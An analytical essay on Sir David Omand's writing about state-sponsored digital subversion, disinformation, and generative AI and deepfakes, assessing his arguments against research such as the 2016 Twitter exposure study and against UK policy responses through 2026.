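# David Omand on AI-enabled disinformation, deepfakes and democratic resilience

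## Omand's career and his 2018 account of digital subversion

Sir David Omand, a former British intelligence chief, has warned since 2018 that hostile states can use the internet to weaken democracies from within, and since 2023 that generative AI (systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) makes this easier. Van Puyvelde (2020), in *Profiles in Intelligence*, traces his career from its start in 1969 at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes. Omand ran GCHQ in the mid-1990s, became the senior civil servant at the Home Office, the interior ministry, in 1997, and served from 2002 to 2005 as the first UK Security and Intelligence Coordinator. He also sat for seven years on the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, and is now a visiting professor in war studies at King's College London.

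Some of his terms need defining. Subversion is a hostile, usually covert, effort to weaken a state's institutions or the public's trust in them. Sedition is inciting people to defy or rise against their own lawful authorities, and a foreign power may sponsor it. Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive, while people who pass on a falsehood in good faith are spreading misinformation. An information operation is an organised effort, often by a state, to influence what a chosen audience believes or does, and it can use true material as well as false. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

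Danylyuk and Watling, in *To Subvert the State*, a study for the London defence think tank RUSI, treat subversion as the covert manipulation of targets to alter their behaviour. Omand uses the term more loosely, to include things states do openly, such as broadcasting.

### An old repertoire on new networks

In the abstract of his *Journal of Cyber Policy* article *The threats from modern digital subversion and sedition*, Omand (2018) calls foreign subversion, and the seditious movements that foreign powers support, "ancient practices of statecraft". He says they share three features: intimidation, propaganda and covert influence operations. In his talks he calls the covert operations "dirty tricks". He described the digital form of each feature in a press briefing shortly before the article appeared and in a lecture two years later.

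The historical claim is easy to support. The Government of Canada's *The Origin, Rise, Definition and Societal Background of Online Influence Operations* goes back to 1271, when Sultan Baybars used a forged letter to persuade the crusaders to give up the castle of Krak des Chevaliers. Its later cases include the "Zinoviev letter", which falsely showed the Labour Party in league with Soviet communists and appeared four days before the British general election of 1924. Another is the British secret service's covert campaign to bring the United States into the Second World War. Soviet operations were known as "active measures", which according to Abrams (2016), in *Beyond Propaganda*, included forgery, covertly placed media stories, agents of influence and front organisations.

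In his lecture *The Future of Deterrence*, Omand (2020) described how Moscow combined intimidation, propaganda and dirty tricks during the Cold War. Intimidation got the West's attention. Propaganda was meant to persuade Western publics that compliance was in their interest, other countries that they should stand aside, and Moscow's own population that the regime was acting for them. He said all of this continues, but a state can now do it digitally, "more easily and at lower cost". In 2019 he had similarly told Prospect magazine that hostile acts in the digital age were "easier and cheaper". Omand presents digital subversion as an easier way to use existing methods, not as a new kind of attack. He told Van Puyvelde that there was "nothing special about these digital dirty tricks" and that others would follow Russia's example.

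In the lecture, digital intimidation means both cyberattacks and trolling that drives unwelcome voices off social media. The article's abstract focuses mainly on attacks against critical infrastructure. The category's boundary is unclear, because in a later article, *Understanding in the age of persistent engagement*, Omand classes Russia's hack of the Kyiv electricity system as sabotage, which he lists separately from subversion. A power cut is probably best read as subversion when its purpose is to frighten a population or its government, but the label then depends on a motive that outsiders have to infer.

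At the briefing, reported in SC Media's *Darkest Hour?*, Omand described the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik as a way for Moscow to frame a debate using a mixture of disinformation, "malinformation" and junk. Malinformation may be true, but someone has stolen it and released it at a chosen moment. Junk, such as clickbait, drowns out factual reporting. The mixture need not persuade anyone of a particular story. Omand suggested that people faced with five incompatible versions of an event conclude that they will never find out what happened, and this "leads to an erosion of belief in truth itself". If that is the aim, counting how many people believed a given falsehood will miss much of the effect.

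The dirty tricks in the 2020 lecture are the theft and release of emails, bogus social media campaigns, automated accounts that amplify angry voices, and "deep fakes and all the rest". That passing mention is the lecture's only reference to AI-made fakes. The email thefts are the best documented of these tricks, and The Moscow Times' *France Accuses Russian Military Intelligence of Repeated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes two cases. In 2016 the hacking group APT28, also called Fancy Bear, was accused of leaking emails from the Democratic Party and Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign to help Donald Trump. In 2017 hackers released thousands of documents from Emmanuel Macron's campaign barely 24 hours before the French vote, which left little time to check them.

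Attribution, the work of establishing who is behind such an operation, was slow in the French case. Paris did not formally name Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, until April 2025, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025). This was eight years after the leak, far too late to help the voters it was meant to reach. The Russian embassy rejected the accusations as unfounded, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slams France's Accusations It Hacked Macron's Campaign* (2025).

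Omand's other running example, Islamic State, fits the three-part scheme less neatly. The group made slick videos and spread them on social media to turn young Muslims in Western Europe against the societies they lived in and to encourage them to attack civilians. This is propaganda with an element of intimidation, and by the definition above it is incitement to sedition, but it involves little of the concealment seen in the Russian cases. The example does support his point about cost, since an armed group without a broadcaster in any European capital could still reach European teenagers.

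### From platform design to foreign interference

The three-part scheme describes what an attacker does, but it does not explain why democracies should be more exposed now than in 1924. Omand (2018) offers an explanation in *Extremism on social media could threaten the foundations of western democracy*, an essay published in *Prospect* that June. His explanation begins with the platforms' business model.

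Social media companies depend commercially on "high-impact" content, because the more striking a post is, the more people will see it. That favours pictures over text and provocation over nuance, and it gives conspiracy theories an audience. Anonymity removes the restraint that people show face to face, so attacks on those with contrary views become cruder. Users also gather with others who share their opinions, and algorithms keep them there by finding material that fits their views. Such groups tend to blame their misfortunes on outsiders, and politics splits into "us versus them".

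Political organisations can buy the same targeting techniques that businesses use. Omand argues that using these techniques to spread falsehoods undermines the informed choice an open society depends on and makes voters lose confidence in public bodies, expertise and leaders. That loss of confidence makes voters easier to manipulate next time.

Foreign states enter Omand's account only at this point, exploiting divisions that already exist. He says the tactics used in the 2016 American election "were designed to heighten polarisation", and cites extremist websites aimed at the alt-right that promoted a border wall with Mexico. He says Russia meant to help Marine Le Pen in France, hoping her agenda would destabilise the country and the EU. He adds that different extremisms sustain each other, with Islamic State's propaganda provoking a counterpart on the far right.

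This short opinion piece cites no research for any of the links, and one could hold without the others. Platforms could reward outrage without hardening anyone's views, and opinion could polarise for domestic reasons unrelated to Moscow. Omand partly concedes the second point when he writes that covert manipulation can come "from without or within the nation".

### The Skripal poisoning

In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. The weapon was a novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. In *From Nudge to Novichok*, a paper for the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats in Helsinki, Omand (2018) treats the attack and its aftermath as one case that shows the whole repertoire in use.

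Intimidation came first. Omand argues that the attackers must have deliberately chosen such a recognisably Russian weapon so that émigrés and serving officials would conclude that Russia was responsible, while Moscow denied everything. He calls this "deliberately implausible deniability". He infers this motive largely from the parallel with Alexander Litvinenko, whom Russian agents killed in London in 2006 with radioactive polonium.

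The propaganda followed within days. Russian officials and state media said that novichok had never existed, that Russia had destroyed its stocks, or that the stocks had ended up in Sweden, the Czech Republic, Slovakia or the United States. Other stories claimed that Britain had poisoned Skripal to spoil the football World Cup or to distract from Brexit. The Foreign Office counted 24 such stories in the first month. Their contradictions would have weakened a campaign meant to persuade, but Omand thinks their purpose was to distract, and that a sufficiently confused public "gives up on any attempt to establish what is real".

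Omand advises officials to expect an adversary to examine every word they say, a lesson he draws from a British mistake. Scientists at the Porton Down defence laboratory had established that the substance was a novichok, but could not tell from its chemistry where it was made. The case against Russia also relied on the history of the Soviet programme, Russia's record of assassinations, and its declared hostility to traitors. The foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, blurred the laboratory's finding with this broader case. When the laboratory's director then correctly said that his scientists could not determine the substance's origin, Moscow presented this as a gap in the British case, and a number of Western politicians repeated the doubt.

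His other lesson is that solidarity among allies matters. By his count, some 30 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials, the largest collective expulsion of alleged Russian intelligence officers in history. He finds "little evidence" that the propaganda worked on Western politicians and publics, and he credits that mainly to this solidarity. He offers no polling, so the judgement is an impression, though an informed one. It also limits his own theory. On his account, a full-scale effort to convince people that the truth was unknowable largely failed because governments had a strong case and made it quickly and together. Governments don't have those advantages when nobody can attribute an election leak for eight years.

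### What the 2016 election data show

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature Communications*, later tested the 2018 argument. It examined the Russian organisation whose staff had posed as Americans online during the 2016 campaign. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account details, in three waves between April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as state-run. They could then check whether the views of people with more Russian material in their feeds had shifted more.

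The results on reach support Omand. Eady and colleagues estimate that about 32 million American Twitter users had at least one post from the Russian accounts in their feeds. But exposure was highly concentrated, with 1% of users accounting for 70% of it and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents, so the material mostly went to people who already favoured Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

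The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinion on eight policy issues, including the border wall that Omand had mentioned. Exposed users also did not come to see the two candidates as further apart, which was the study's measure of polarisation. The model's central estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78, so a small effect in Trump's favour is still possible. But Twitter reached only about a fifth of American adults at the time, so even a rise of 0.78 points among respondents would be less than a fifth of a point across the whole electorate.

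The study has limits. Its data are observational, so they cannot establish cause, and they show which posts were in a user's feed but not which ones the user read. They cover only Twitter, while Facebook has estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years. Most important for Omand's scheme, the study counts troll posts and so leaves out the hacked emails, which reached voters largely through ordinary news coverage.

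Omand's 2018 writings mostly concern what Russia intended, and they do not claim that it changed the American election result. He went further at the launch of his book on intelligence analysis, saying that online manipulation "may have had a big impact" in the Brexit referendum, though he gave no evidence (Omand, 2020, *Book Launch*). The Twitter study does not cover that vote, but it is a reason to want evidence for his claim.

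The study did not measure trust in elections or institutions, so it does not test his claim about trust. Its design would also have struggled to detect the most likely way for the campaign to have reduced trust, because it compares people who had many Russian posts in their feeds with people who had few or none. If Americans lost faith in their elections because of years of news reports that Russia had interfered, both groups were exposed to the same news, and the comparison would show no difference. Eady and colleagues raise this possibility, suggesting that the campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful", and that the resulting mistrust may have made people more willing to believe claims of fraud in 2020.

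That is a conjecture, and it conflicts with Omand's causal chain, in which falsehoods erode trust directly. If it is right, the alarm causes much of the damage, and warnings like his add to it. He seems aware of the risk, and in his later article on persistent engagement he cautions against "seeing our adversaries as all-powerful". But he also believes that publicity protects people. He said at the launch that once they understand how online manipulation works, "a lot of this stuff loses its power". Publicity could plausibly make voters harder to fool with false stories but also more willing to believe that someone rigged the last election.

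## Omand's proposals for resilience, and what Britain adopted

At the 2018 briefing where he described intimidation, propaganda and dirty tricks, Omand argued that each needed its own defence. According to SC Media, he wanted better cyber defence against intimidation, above all for critical infrastructure. He wanted governments to counter propaganda by encouraging free speech, rebutting false claims faster and winning the arguments. To counter dirty tricks, he wanted good intelligence and more openness about it, so that journalists could investigate and expose operations, as they had exposed Russia's troll factories. In the abstract of his 2018 article, Omand considers only responses consistent with liberal values and freedom of speech.

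Rebuttal seems the weakest of these defences. When many incompatible stories are circulating, an official denial can become just one more, and it helps only if people already trust whoever issues it. Omand recognised this and said that a government needs a reputation for telling the truth. But reputations take years to build, and the British government's is poor. A House of Lords Library briefing (2026) for a debate on threats to democratic institutions cites a 2025 finding that only 12% of the public trusted governments always or most of the time to put the country's interest before their party's.

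Omand also complained at the briefing that it was hard to tell which department was in charge of countering the threat, and that people too readily accept claims that fit their view of the world. He argued that schools should therefore teach critical thinking, and developed this point into a book.

### The citizen as analyst

*How Spies Think* (2020) aims to "empower ordinary people to take better decisions", in a line quoted by The Spectator (2020). In a podcast interview, Recorded Future's *A Call to Arms In Favor of Rationality* (2021), Omand said he wrote it in "almost a state of anger" at how social media had treated the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election. In his account, people first wish a claim were true, then after enough repetition think it might be, and eventually treat it as if it were. He saw the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021 as a result. He worries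 that wanting something distorts people's analysis of the facts, but he does not ask them to suppress their feelings, since any decision depends partly on what they want.

Omand's method for the analysis is SEES, which stands for situational awareness, explanation, estimates and strategic notice. Situational awareness means establishing what is happening, where and when, while accepting that the information is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Explanation means establishing why and how it is happening. On the Janes intelligence podcast, Omand gave the example of a young man accused of throwing a bottle at a police patrol. His fingerprints are on the bottle, but the mob may have taken it from his recycling bin. Omand advises choosing the explanation with the least evidence against it, because people who look hard enough can find some evidence for almost any theory.

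Estimates describe how events may unfold under stated assumptions. In 1990, for example, Saddam Hussein's decision on whether to send tanks into Kuwait probably depended on what he thought the United States would do, so analysts had to state their assumptions about his beliefs. Strategic notice means looking far enough ahead to prepare for a surprise, which only helps if someone acts on the warning. Omand recalled that officials had long ranked a pandemic as the most dangerous event on the government's risk register, yet Britain entered the Covid-19 pandemic without adequate stockpiles.

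The book also teaches Bayesian updating, a rule for changing a belief by the right amount when new evidence arrives. McKend (2023), in *How spies think*, a police detective's review, complains of its "fiendish-looking equation", but the rule is short. In the form the University of Edinburgh gives, it is:

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

The prior odds are how strongly someone favours one hypothesis over another before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* explains that the analyst assumes each hypothesis is true in turn and asks how likely the evidence would then be.

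The following example is not Omand's. A recording of a candidate appears a few days before a vote, and a reader gives it a 30% chance of being genuine, or odds of 3 to 7. She then learns that no news outlet can find the original, which she thinks is four times as likely if the recording is fake as if it is genuine. Multiplying 3/7 by 1/4 gives new odds of 3 to 28, so the chance that it is genuine is 3 in 31, or about 10%. It may be easier to picture 100 such recordings, 30 genuine and 70 fake. If the original is missing for a fifth of the genuine ones and four-fifths of the fakes, that leaves 6 genuine recordings and 56 fakes, and 6 out of 62 is about 10%.

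The result depends heavily on her guesses. A whistleblower might well hide the original, so perhaps its absence is only one and a half times as likely with a fake, and the chance falls only to 22%. Someone who accepted the fourfold figure but began at 70%, perhaps because he dislikes the candidate, would still end at 37%. Ten websites repeating that nobody can find the original count as one piece of evidence. People can use the rule to work out which way and how far to change their estimate, but they have to supply the numbers themselves.

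Omand's own career is a reason to doubt that this training would be enough. He sat on the Joint Intelligence Committee before the Iraq war, and told Recorded Future that its members, convinced that Saddam possessed banned weapons, attributed the lack of evidence to his skill at deception. Omand's main remedy is to analyse in a team, with someone assigned to argue the opposite case and a leader who protects dissenters, but a voter looking at a phone has no such team. He is also inconsistent about how much knowing one's biases helps. He told Janes that "a lot of the risk evaporates" once people understand them, but according to Inverse's *You need to start thinking like a spy*, he writes in the book that awareness gives little protection, which fits the Iraq case better.

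Diplomatic Courier's *Ten Lessons in Intelligence*, an admiring review, calls it "a bridge too far" to expect the public to match professional analysts. The reviewer describes a relative who believed several thousand Chinese troops were in Canada and would not change their mind whatever the evidence. Omand himself told Inverse that facts alone do not persuade committed conspiracy theorists, and that the truth has to be made as emotionally satisfying as the conspiracy. SEES probably works best with people who have not yet taken a side.

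The book ends with a fictional account of enemies at home and abroad destabilising Britain in 2027 through cyberattacks and false information, including deepfakes.

### The 2021 plan

Omand set out the government's part in resilience most fully in July 2021, in *Implementing the UK Integrated Review*, an essay for King's College London. The Integrated Review, the government's recently published strategy for security and foreign policy, mentioned many measures against hostile information operations, but Omand argued that it did not explain how to make them work together. He proposed grouping the measures into four campaigns, modelled on the way Britain already defended its computer networks.

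| Campaign | Lead department | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Cabinet Office | Joint analysis and attribution of hostile activity; MI5, the domestic security service, to lead on intelligence, with help from other agencies and the Electoral Commission |
| Deflect | Culture department, with the Home Office | Regulation of online platforms; media literacy; public exposure of disinformation; a campaign explaining social media and advertising technology; critical thinking in schools |
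| Defend | Home Office | New offences covering covert influence operations; a register of foreign agents; wider protection against cyberattack; very rapid rebuttal of false stories; proper funding for the BBC World Service |
| Deter | Cabinet Office | Offensive cyber operations to make hostile campaigns harder and costlier, under the direction of a committee of ministers or officials |

His introduction lists "disrupt" where his heading has "defend". "Defend" fits better, since that campaign is mostly protective and the offensive work falls under "deter".

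The government had already promised the platform regulation, media literacy strategy, new offences and register that Omand proposed, so their later introduction is no evidence that ministers followed him. His main additions were an allocation of responsibility and a set of ethical limits. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had already identified the problem of responsibility in its July 2020 report on Russia, which called the defence of democratic processes a "hot potato" that no organisation wanted to own and recommended that MI5 take the operational lead.

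The ethical limits matter because Omand was asking the state to influence people's minds, sometimes covertly. He took six principles from the just war tradition, the body of thought about when and how states may rightly use force:

- Right intention: officials act with integrity and for motives they could defend, taking special care over how covert messages abroad affect people at home.
- Proportionality: the ethical risk of an operation matches the seriousness of the harm it is meant to reduce.
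- Right authority: the greater the risk, the more senior the person who must approve it, with a record of who agreed to what.
- Discrimination: planners avoid harm to bystanders, including the families of those running hostile campaigns.
- Reasonable prospect of success: planners give good grounds for expecting the operation to work, and afterwards check whether it did.
- Necessity: nobody runs a risky operation if a less risky one could achieve the same end.

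Omand discusses AI in this essay only as a tool for the defenders. He says the principles apply when a campaign uses AI, and in discussing the principle of discrimination he worries that machine-learning systems could disrupt hostile networks too quickly for anyone to foresee the damage.

The requirement for a prospect of success is hard to meet. Eady and colleagues found no measurable change in opinion among Americans who had Russian troll posts in their feeds, and a British planner proposing a similar campaign would have trouble showing that it would do any better. Omand calls for analysis after each operation to build up evidence, which suggests he thought the evidence was thin.

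He also argues that Britain should tell the truth even when it conceals its role. His precedents are the Political Warfare Executive of the Second World War and the Foreign Office's Information Research Department, which during the Cold War helped publicise dissidents' writings about the Soviet prison camps. Readers did not know British officials were involved, but what they read was true. His counterexample is Northern Ireland in the 1970s, where suggestions that Britain approved of "black propaganda" made success harder. His argument is partly practical, since messages aimed at a foreign audience also reach the rest of the world and the British public, and officials who lie to one audience may lose the trust of all three.

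Omand's account of the Information Research Department is generous, since declassified files show that it also produced forgeries. Covert influence does less harm when the content is true, but hiding an article's real sponsor is still a problem in principle because it misleads readers about who is addressing them and why. People in London would object if Moscow did the same.

### What Britain has built since

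The government has delivered most of the legislation it promised in 2021. The National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference and provided for the foreign influence registration scheme, under which people who act in Britain at the direction of a foreign state must declare it or face prosecution. The scheme took effect in July 2025, four years after Omand's essay. The House of Lords Library notes that the government announced a further bill in May 2026. It would let ministers designate organisations involved in foreign state threats and would make it a crime to support them.

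Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required platforms to take steps to remove illegal disinformation, including state-sponsored material that falls under the foreign interference offence. This duty doesn't cover most false statements, because they are legal. It also depends on attribution, since the same post may be criminal if it comes from a Russian agency and lawful if it comes from a voter in Leeds. Platforms have to judge the source within hours or days, whereas France took eight years to attribute the Macron leak.

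Education has moved more slowly. Omand asked schools to teach critical thinking in 2018. In July 2025 a House of Lords committee was still calling for media literacy throughout the national curriculum, a senior minister to drive the work and a public awareness campaign. The government published a media literacy action plan for 2026–29 in March 2026 and promised a revised curriculum.

For deterrence, Britain has sanctioned people and organisations that run Russia's information campaigns, and it has the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of GCHQ, the foreign intelligence service MI6 and the Ministry of Defence. Cormac reports in The Spectator that the force published an account of its work, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. Publishing it goes some way towards the accountability Omand wanted. But in terms close to those Omand uses for Russia's activities, Cormac describes the force's operations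 as unacknowledged interference in the affairs of others, and sees little in them beyond propaganda, influence and sabotage on a new platform.

Omand complained in 2018 that nobody could tell who was in charge, and coordination remained the obvious gap in 2026. The Defending Democracy Taskforce brings together ministers, police and intelligence officials, but its job is to protect parties, elected officials and electoral infrastructure, which is narrower than protecting public debate. In March 2026 Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, published a review of foreign financial interference. The government had commissioned it after a court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, for taking bribes linked to Russia. Rycroft found no immediate crisis of democratic legitimacy, and said that pressing "the panic button" would help those trying to undermine trust.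 But he wanted the government to make hostile online interference a far higher priority and put a named minister and senior official in charge. The same month a parliamentary committee on national security called the system "disjointed, slow, retrospective and underpowered".

Also in March 2026, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee proposed a National Counter Disinformation Centre similar to bodies in France and Sweden. France's agency, VIGINUM, detects foreign digital interference and has exposed Russian operations around the Paris Olympics. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency also helps public bodies, companies and the population resist such campaigns. The government replied on 8 June that it would take the idea into account. Three days later, VIGINUM accused an Israeli firm, BlackCore, of interfering online before the Scottish parliamentary elections for an unidentified client.

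At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence. According to Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*, it will "detect, attribute and disrupt" attacks by hostile states, working with intelligence agencies, government departments, police and social media companies. Burnham said Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC, and that AI would multiply the threat. He had only asked security chiefs to begin work, so the centre has no record to judge yet.

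The wording resembles Omand's, and a single centre would address his complaint about divided responsibility, but no available evidence shows that he influenced it. The idea can be traced more clearly to Parliament, where the Commons Science and Technology Committee had also recommended a single body in July 2025. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, welcomed the announcement but warned that it did not address domestic misinformation. Omand's plan does not address it either. The plan deals with subversion from overseas, although he wrote in 2018 that covert manipulation can also come from within a country.

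### The free-speech objection

Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, called the new centre a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Jankowicz (2026) replies that there is no evidence of censorship, and that Burnham stressed helping people become more resilient, not removing their posts. Jankowicz has a stake in the argument, having led an American board that was brought down by the same accusation. But she also criticises Burnham for not explaining what "disrupt" means and for not saying what the centre will not do, such as censor domestic speech. She thinks he made matters worse by using Russia's amplification of far-right narratives as an example, because it invited people on the right to see themselves as the target.

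Because foreign states exploit existing divisions, their messages often match what many citizens sincerely believe. An agency that suppresses a Russian campaign about immigration may also silence British people who share its posts or simply agree with them. Concentrating on foreign states reduces but does not eliminate this serious risk.

Omand offers his six principles as part of the reply, together with oversight by the Intelligence and Security Committee and by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who supervises the state's use of intrusive powers. These safeguards do constrain covert operations, but they do much less to help someone whose post a platform has wrongly removed. Omand is also less protective of speech on platforms than his 2018 remarks on propaganda suggest. In the Recorded Future interview he said that companies should label harmful material "or better still remove it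 altogether". At his book launch he accepted that companies would sometimes suppress things unnecessarily, but thought this was better than having nobody police the platforms, as long as they removed most of the harmful material. That position is defensible, but it concedes part of the critics' argument.

In 2021 Omand recommended learning from the campaign to protect the 2020 US presidential election, which Chris Krebs ran as head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Donald Trump had already dismissed Krebs in November 2020, after the agency contradicted his claims of fraud. In early 2025, with Trump back in office, the agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave and paused its election-security work for a review. That April Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and accused the agency of censorship. The Department of Homeland Security set up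 the Disinformation Governance Board, which Jankowicz led, in 2022 and closed it the same year.

Omand's safeguards concern how officials behave, but good behaviour may not protect a body that a large party regards as its enemy. If a prime minister creates a centre simply by announcing it, a successor can close it just as easily. An Act of Parliament that defined the centre's remit and barred it from acting against lawful speech by people in Britain would answer more of the objection than principles that officials apply mostly in secret.

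## Omand's warnings about generative AI, 2023–24

Until 2023 Omand had said little about AI-made content beyond passing mentions of deepfakes. His fullest statement on generative AI is only a few sentences long and appears in *The Spying Game Will Find a Use for AI*, an essay about intelligence officers and technology published by Engelsberg Ideas. The essay is undated, but he probably wrote it in 2023, because it mentions both ChatGPT and Bard, the chatbot that Google opened to the public in March 2023 and renamed Gemini in February 2024.

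### The Engelsberg essay

Most of the essay is history. Omand describes how spies tapped telegraph cables in the American Civil War, intercepted radio in the First World War and used Colossus, an early computer, against German ciphers in the Second. He expects spies to adopt large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, in the same way. These models are "astonishingly good at summarising information from the web", he writes, and can help an analyst keep up with foreign media and academic work.

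Omand warns that language models and image generators invent facts, make deepfakes easier to create, and can express "unpleasant biases" that depend on their training data. He calls these tools "natural agents of social media subversion". He concludes that hostile states have "considerably more opportunity" to interfere covertly in democratic debates and to undermine people's confidence that they can tell truth from falsehood.

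Omand does not separate these claims, but some are much stronger than others. His claim about deepfakes is the easiest to accept. It concerns cost, and it extends his point since 2018 that digital methods are easier and cheaper. It does not address whether anyone will believe the fakes.

A model's invented facts and biases have a weaker connection to subversion. A propagandist can ask a model for a falsehood and has little use for its random mistakes. Those mistakes are more dangerous to a voter who asks a chatbot where a candidate stands. Bias could help a hostile state if it made a model better at producing inflammatory posts, but Omand does not explain how this would work.

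A subverter would probably gain more from the models' ability to write coherent text quickly, which Omand lists as one of their strengths. The Russian organisation that interfered in 2016 employed people to post as Americans, whereas a language model can write such posts in idiomatic English in any quantity. Omand comes closest to this point in his last line, where he says he wrote the essay without ChatGPT or Bard and asks how the reader could have told if he had used them.

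How much opportunity cheaper production adds for hostile states depends on what held them back before. The Twitter study by Eady and colleagues suggests that in 2016 reaching persuadable people was a bigger obstacle than writing enough posts, and making posts more cheaply does not by itself reach new readers. AI might also help states reach people, by tailoring messages or running more convincing accounts, but Omand does not discuss this. He claims only that the opportunity has grown, and he gives no example of a state using it.

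Omand's claim about confidence extends his 2018 argument that incompatible stories make people give up on finding the truth. A recording used to be one way to settle which story was right, but easily made fakes weaken it as evidence. People can lose confidence just by knowing that deepfakes exist, even if they have never seen one. A politician caught on a genuine recording can then call it fake, though Omand does not discuss this possibility. The claim about confidence is his most serious if it is right, but it is also the hardest to test.

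Omand does not reconcile the warning with his enthusiasm for AI as an analyst's tool. An analyst who relies on a model to summarise the foreign press may take in an invented fact at the first step of SEES, situational awareness, and then build an explanation and a forecast on it. Omand mentions the risk of invented facts but offers no way to guard against it. He also does not consider whether British agencies might themselves use generative AI for covert influence. His 2021 argument that Britain should tell the truth even when it conceals its role would presumably rule out deepfakes.

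He was similarly balanced in June 2023, when he promoted a new book on BBC Radio 4. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, he said that general intelligence was a long way off and that he worried about AI "in the wrong hands". He called the upside enormous, citing new medicines and the benefit to the British economy. British officials gave similar warnings. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, said in its 2023 annual review that AI threatened the next national election, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page. In December 2026 the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, said AI was being used "to accelerate conflict, and drive mistrust", according to AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

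### Pollution, supply chains and the printing press

Omand returned to the subject on the SuperCreativity podcast in June 2024, the month before the British general election. He said that AI was adding to a "polluted information environment" and that clear thinking remained the remedy.

Pollution is a broader idea than subversion. It builds up from many sources, most of them not meant to do harm, so it covers chatbot errors and AI-written clickbait as well as Russian fakes. The models' invented facts fit better here than in the essay, which treated them as an aid to hostile states. But governments have mostly dealt with pollution by controlling it at source, whereas relying on clear thinking leaves people to protect themselves. Omand does support controls at source, since his 2021 plan included regulation of online platforms.

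Clear thinking can still help people who cannot trust their eyes and ears. They can ask who released a recording and whether anybody has the original. But a journalist may need days to find out where a recording came from, while a forger can make another in minutes, and most voters won't try to check.

An earlier podcast suggests a remedy that depends less on individual voters. In Technology and Security's *Intelligence, AI, Five Eyes & Resilience with Sir David Omand* (2024), he and the host, Miah Hammond-Errey, discussed why societies need resilient information systems. The published summary compares flows of information to supply chains. The episode came out on 15 May 2024, but Hammond-Errey introduces *How to Survive a Crisis* as a forthcoming book, and the hardback appeared in June 2023. Unless she meant the 2024 paperback, they recorded the conversation about a year before the episode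 came out, so it does not show what he thought as the 2024 elections approached.

The comparison is useful because manufacturers worry about their suppliers' suppliers, while readers seldom do. Several newspapers may carry a story that rests on one clip from one anonymous account, so their reports seem to confirm each other but would all be wrong if the clip were fake. A manufacturer would keep records of where its parts came from and have another supplier ready. In news, that work falls mainly to broadcasters, agencies and platforms, since voters cannot inspect the chain. The comparison fails in one respect, because no car maker wants faulty brakes, but many people would like a damaging story about a politician they dislike to be true.

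On the SuperCreativity podcast, Omand also said that within five to ten years AI might unsettle the world as the printing press had. The analogy is apt in some ways. Printing made copying so cheap that people outside the Church and the royal courts could reach a mass audience, and the authorities lost much of their control over what people read. The benefits and harms came together, because the same presses produced works of astronomy and manuals for hunting witches. Anyone in the 1450s would have struggled to predict the result.

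Omand's timescale of five to ten years does not come from the printing analogy. Martin Luther published his theses against the Church in 1517, some sixty years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, and Europe's wars of religion continued into the next century. Omand may have other good reasons to expect AI to spread much faster, since the networks and devices that carry it already exist. Five to ten years from June 2024 is between 2029 and 2034, so nobody can yet say whether he was right.

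The analogy also leaves out what is new about generative AI. A language model composes text and can write a different version for each reader, whereas a press prints identical copies of what a person has written. An image generator can fabricate what looks like evidence. The internet is a closer match for the press because it made distribution almost free.

A bigger problem for Omand is that no foreign power planned the upheaval that followed printing. The analogy supports a prediction of general disruption, but is little help in predicting subversion by hostile states. It also weakens the case for clear thinking as the main remedy. Readers learned to live with print partly because publishers acquired reputations to protect, scholars made a habit of citing sources, and courts punished libel. Those institutions took generations to build, and because of them readers did not have to judge every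 page for themselves.

### A fake released days before a vote

The publisher's description of Omand's *How to Survive a Crisis* (2023) lists "the threat of AI" among the crises that await readers. The book's most useful idea for elections is its distinction between an emergency and a crisis, which Omand explained again in March 2026 on The International Risk Podcast's *Securing the State*. In an emergency, the people in charge know to take out their plans, call the emergency services and assemble a team. Events in a crisis are too novel, or combine in too unfamiliar a way, for the person at the top to know what to do, and the crisis becomes a disaster if nobody gets it under control. Omand's test for a crisis is whether the levers have turned to rubber, so that a leader pulls them and nothing happens on the ground.

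The difference therefore depends as much on preparation as on the size of the event. On Radio 4 he said that for those who have rehearsed and invested in resilience, a shock "just becomes another of those emergencies you know how to cope with". According to the Dutch military journal Militaire Spectator (2024), he writes of "crisis survival" and avoids the usual term, crisis management.

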